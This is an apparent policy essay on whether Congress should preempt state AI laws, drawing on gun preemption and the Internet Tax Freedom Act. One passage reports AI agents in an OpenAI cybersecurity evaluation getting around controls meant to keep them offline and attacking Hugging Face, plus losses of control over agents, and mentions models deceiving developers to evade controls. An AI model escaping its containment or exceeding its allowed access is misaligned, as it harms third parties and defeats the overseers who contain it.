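Rules on carrying guns depend on where the person is, but guns also move from places with weak laws to places with strict ones. This trafficking makes local rules on sales less effective, which is a good reason for state or federal rules that cover a wider area. It does little to justify the kind of preemption most states adopted, because voiding a city's rule on gun sales does not stop guns arriving from elsewhere. A statewide or national minimum would help while still letting cities be stricter.

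Harmful AI services cross borders in a similar way. Minnesota can threaten xAI with a $500,000 penalty for each violation of its ban on tools that make fake nude images, but it would struggle to collect from an anonymous website run from another country. A federal ban would help investigators pursue more of these operators, but removing Minnesota's ban without replacing it would only make such tools easier to offer.

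A federal ceiling, which limits how strict state rules can be, can lower costs for companies that face too many of them. Congress needs to set a floor, or minimum standard, to stop harm that comes in from places with weak rules.

### Foreign developers and downloadable models

Even a federal rule does not reach every developer. Congress can require foreign companies that sell AI services in the United States to follow American rules, and federal officials can pressure the American businesses that process their payments or distribute their apps. These companies then have roughly the same choices as the pork producers. But a developer with no staff, property or customers in the country has little reason to obey.

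According to Fortune's article, Chinese companies benefit from having one national set of rules at home. That advantage is smaller in the American market, because a state law on chatbots can cover a Chinese company serving people in the state as well as an American one. The law may be harder to enforce against the Chinese company, which is a reason for federal help with enforcement but not for exempting American companies.

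Open-weight models are harder to control. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so that people can download the model, run it on their own computers and modify it. Nobody can reliably recall these copies. Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China have both released such models.

This limits what some of the proposed federal duties could achieve. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order a company to suspend a dangerous model, but that would not switch off copies on other people's computers. Developers also cannot report every incident if they cannot see how people use those copies. Duties that apply before release are more useful. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, for example, would have required developers to publish information about a new model's risks by the time they deployed it. A foreign developer could still release a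 model without publishing that information. Congress could then regulate American companies that host the model or build products on it, which would cover much of its commercial use but not private use.

A downloaded model resembles a gun more than an online service does, because a person keeps it in a particular place. State laws against using AI to make sexual images of people without their consent can apply to someone who makes them at home with a foreign model, even when nobody can make the developer obey. Police may have trouble finding that person, and copying a model is much easier than smuggling a gun. But a moratorium that voided state laws on AI use would remove some of the few rules that still work against misuse of open-weight models.

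### The case for national rules and the case for voiding state rules

There are good reasons for national AI rules. The federal government can pay for technical expertise that few states have, put more pressure on foreign companies, and protect people in states with no AI laws. None of these requires Congress to void state rules. The Senate bill that Stan describes combines a duty of care for developers with an override of state AI laws, but Congress could pass the duty without the override, and it would still protect someone in Alabama if California kept SB 53.

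Perault and Ramaswamy would have Congress govern the national AI market and let states police harmful uses. This division makes sense for rules that change how developers train models, since one state's rule can affect everyone and two states' rules can conflict. Congress is the right body to resolve such conflicts. The division is less persuasive for safety frameworks and incident reports, because a developer can satisfy several states with much the same work.

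Hung favours arrangements between full preemption and none, such as federal minimum standards and waivers that let states depart from a federal rule. Congress could also void only state laws that prevent a developer from offering one model nationwide. A state that wanted its own training rule would then have to ask for a waiver, as California did for car emissions. State rules on hiring tools and chatbots would stay in force unless they required a different model.

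Developers may refuse to support federal duties without broader preemption, and members of Congress may accept it to pass a bill. But the patchwork argument justifies voiding only state rules that conflict with one another or whose combined cost is out of proportion to the protection they give. So far, the published estimates do not show that the frontier laws meet either condition.

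## How long a preemption rule lasts when the technology changes fast

As AI changes, a federal clause that voids the right state AI laws today could, within a few years, void laws that should stand. Florida's legislators faced less of that risk when they barred local gun rules in 1987, because a pistol made that year works much like one sold now, and people still argue over who may own it and where they may carry it. Home-made guns are the main exception, and courts have struggled to apply statutes written before gun parts could be printed.

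### What a freeze in January 2025 would have missed

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent in November 2026. The newer model used tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but tools probably explain only part of the rise.

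If Congress had preempted state AI regulation in January 2025, when the test came out, a three-year bar would still have thirteen months left in December 2026, and a ten-year bar would last until January 2035. California, New York and Illinois all passed their frontier AI laws after January 2025, so none of them could enforce those laws under either bar.

A knowledge test does not measure how dangerous a model is, so the scores alone don't show that states need those laws. An incident in July 2026 is more direct evidence that new risks can appear within a short term. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California alleges that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity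 failures* (2026).

The models were still in testing, so a law on AI products offered to the public might not have covered them. A state could respond with a rule on how companies isolate models during tests. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would probably have barred such a rule for three years, because its definition of development included evaluating a model before release. The draft had its own audits and incident reports, but states could not have added to them until the three years ended.

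California instead sued OpenAI in November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Most of the federal bills would preserve general laws like these, so states would still have some way to respond to new problems even under a long ban. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the state first has to find out what happened. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

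### How preemption becomes hard to undo

Legislators can repeal a preemption clause whenever they have the votes, but Colorado is the only state that has repealed much of its gun preemption law.

Preemption clauses are hard to repeal partly because the people who benefit from them are organised and most of the people who lose from them are not. The NRA can tell its members exactly what they would lose if a state repealed its clause, but nobody can say which ordinances cities would have passed without the clause, or whose lives those ordinances would have saved. A repeal also has to get through committees, both chambers and usually a governor, so its opponents need to stop it only once, as happened in Minnesota with a tied committee vote.

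Penalties reduce the pressure for repeal. Florida's made some city officials afraid even to ask the legislature for stricter gun laws.

Habit would also help a ban last. AI companies would design products and write contracts assuming that state rules did not apply, then complain that ending the ban was disruptive. States would lose practice at regulating AI, since an attorney general who cannot enforce AI laws has little reason to hire people who understand the technology. A state could therefore be less able to regulate after a ten-year ban than before it. Hung objects that the House's moratorium would have ended state experiments with AI rules. Without those experiments, opponents of the ban would have had less evidence that stricter rules work.

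Bullock points out that AI laws have been far easier to pass in the states than in Congress, and worries that the June draft could lock in an inadequate 2026 framework "indefinitely". The draft's preemption had a three-year limit, so whether that happens would depend on what Congress did when the limit ran out.

### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

Congress has temporarily banned state rules for a new technology before. In 1998 it barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access and from taxing online sales more heavily than similar offline sales. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) lists eight extensions before the ban became permanent.

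| Year | What Congress did | What else it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Banned the taxes for three years | Let 13 states that already taxed internet access continue |
| 2001 | Extended the ban to November 2003 | Nothing |
| 2004 | Revived the ban until November 2007, after it had lapsed | Added DSL, a form of broadband over telephone lines, and left out internet phone calls |
| 2007 | Extended the ban to November 2014 | Stopped states that had dropped their taxes from bringing them back |
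| 2014–2015 | Passed five short extensions | Nothing |
| 2016 | Made the ban permanent | Ended the remaining states' exemption in June 2020 |

The end dates helped at first. By 2004 some states were taxing DSL as a telecommunications service rather than as internet access. Congress had to return to the law anyway, so it settled the question and ordered a study of what the ban cost states. Congress took much less care with the later renewals. It put the five short extensions, one for only 11 days, into spending bills and did not change the definitions.

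By 2007 the argument was mostly about how long the ban on taxing internet access should last. ABC News' *Government Groups Oppose Internet Tax Ban* quotes David Quam of the National Governors Association, who wanted another end date because "the temporary provision keeps everyone honest." Quam feared that internet providers would try to bring more services under a permanent ban. Broderick Johnson, who spoke for an industry coalition called Don't Tax Our Web, wanted a permanent ban and saw no evidence that providers had tried to bring more services under it. Johnson said "that debate is now over" about whether states should tax access at all, according to Internet News' *Internet Access Tax Ban*.

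Gattuso (2014), in *Read My Bits*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued against the deadlines because repeated renewals had caused constant concern that the protection would end. Mazerov, in *Mazerov on the Risks of Permanently Banning Sales Taxes on Internet Access*, replied that Congress had meant to help an infant industry and that the internet no longer was one. By one estimate reported by the Congressional Research Service, state and local governments could have raised up to $6.5 billion a year without the ban if all of them had applied their sales taxes to internet access.

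The ban outlasted its end dates, perhaps because people liked it. Governors had asked for it to be temporary but had not asked for its repeal, and a tax on internet access would have appeared on households' monthly bills. Judging by the resistance to the 2025 moratorium, a ban on state AI laws would have many more opponents at each renewal. The Act shows that Congress can make a temporary ban permanent, but it is weaker evidence that Congress would do so for AI.

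Leaving out an end date is no safer than setting one. In 1959 Congress limited states' power to tax the income of companies based elsewhere while it studied the subject. The Tax Adviser's *State tax history at the United States 250th anniversary* notes that Congress meant the law to be temporary but never gave it an expiry date. The study, more than 1,000 pages long, came out in the early 1960s, but the law remains in its original form, which deals with sales of physical goods. Attempts over several decades to update it have failed.

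#### A 1998 law and newer products

The Internet Tax Freedom Act, passed in 1998, is also becoming outdated. No federal agency may issue guidance on it, so courts have to apply its terms to products that did not exist when it passed. MTC's *White Paper Section on Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2026), a draft from an association of state tax agencies, gives the example of a record sold in a shop and a music streaming service. If the two are "similar", a state may not tax the streaming service more heavily, but the Act does not define "similar".

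In 2023 an Arizona court held that a tax on automated payroll software did not violate the Act, even though the state did not tax the same work done by hand. The court reasoned that the difference was in how the company did business, not in whether it used the internet.

In *Internet Tax Freedom Still Matters Today*, the National Taxpayers Union, an early supporter of the Internet Tax Freedom Act, cites the law against proposals to tax the computing power used for AI. That reading is doubtful because the Act's ban on discriminatory taxes, as the Multistate Tax Commission explains, compares things done over the internet with similar things done by other means. A tax on all large-scale computing, online or not, would not obviously treat the two differently.

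Technology companies have also offered the Act as a model for AI preemption. *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025), by the industry association CCIA, argues that a pause on state AI rules would repeat a strategy that helped the internet grow. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, answers that the Act covered one well-defined activity and the moratorium did not. The dispute over DSL supports that answer. Congress had to redefine even "internet access" within six years, and "artificial intelligence" is a much vaguer term for a technology that is changing faster.

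### State laws age too

Supporters of preemption can fairly reply that state laws also go out of date. Colorado replaced its AI Act before the original took effect. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and to report some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in by a model at another company might fit neither description if nobody was injured. Texas's legislature holds a regular session only every other year, so it has not held one since passing its AI act in June 2025.

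Each state would have to fix its own outdated law, while a federal agency with rulemaking power could make one change for the whole country. Bullock notes that Illinois's frontier law gives no agency explicit rulemaking power, so only the legislature can make its vague audit standards more precise. New York gives its Department of Financial Services some rulemaking power, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the US Commerce Department could.

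State lawmakers who opposed the 2025 moratorium argued that states can be "more nimble in their response" to AI than Congress, according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers*. States have so far passed laws faster, with three enacting frontier AI laws before Congress enacted any. But an agency that already has authority from Congress could move faster than either, because it can revise a rule without a legislative vote.

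Whether it would do so depends on who runs it. Bullock doubts that the Commerce Department would prioritise AI safety under Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has generally been sceptical of such concerns. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe the opposite danger, that a single regulator can hold up useful products. Critics say the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do this.

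Federal officials can also act quickly without a new law, but they don't always act well. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from everyone. Bullock calls the legal basis questionable and objects that the company got no due process.

An expert agency with clear powers would help with this, but states would still need room to act in case the agency did too little.

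### Designs that allow for change

A sunset works only if Congress has a real choice when the date arrives. The June draft would have ended the federal regulator's authority at the same time as the preemption. That would have put pressure on members who wanted to keep the audits to renew both, quite possibly in a last-minute spending bill. Congress could instead give only the preemption an end date and make the federal duties permanent. States would then get their power back automatically unless supporters of preemption won a vote to extend it. As with any sunset, companies would be less certain about the rules after that date.

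A federal floor leaves states free to respond as the technology changes. The Center for American Progress cites the Clean Air Act, under which federal standards set a baseline and states may adopt stronger protections. The federal minimum can still become outdated, but a state can pass stronger rules in its next legislative session. However, a floor does not help a developer when two states pass conflicting rules on AI training.

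The Clean Air Act lets California set its own emission standards for new cars if the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. Other states may copy those standards, so a response to a new problem can spread without each state writing its own rules.

The waiver has proved vulnerable to politics. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling three of California's waivers, including one for a rule to phase out sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and California sued. A state that needed a waiver for an AI law would face the same risk. An agency could also block a request by not answering it, though Congress could prevent that by having unanswered requests count as approved after a fixed number of days.

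Under delegated rulemaking, Congress sets the goals in a statute and lets an agency write and update the details. The June draft, for example, would have let the Commerce Department raise the minimum quality of safety frameworks as models improved. The internet tax law has no such mechanism, so judges must decide whether streaming is like a record. But courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly, so Congress would have to state plainly which definitions and thresholds the agency may change, and let it tighten as well as loosen them. If the statute voided state law and the agency never wrote its rules, developers could have few duties under state or federal law.

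Congress could avoid that by having preemption start only once the federal rules are in force. A company that dislikes regulation would then have a reason to help finish those rules, whereas under immediate preemption it gains from every delay. The company would also have a reason to push for weak rules, so the statute should list what the rules must contain before they can preempt any state law.

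A later administration could still repeal the federal rules after preemption begins. Congress could plan for that by letting state laws take effect again whenever the matching federal rule is no longer in force. Congress would find it harder to deal with an agency that kept its rules but didn't enforce them, as some Florida counties did with their background checks for gun sales. States would then need the power to enforce the federal rules themselves, which the FRONTIER Act offers to any state attorney general.
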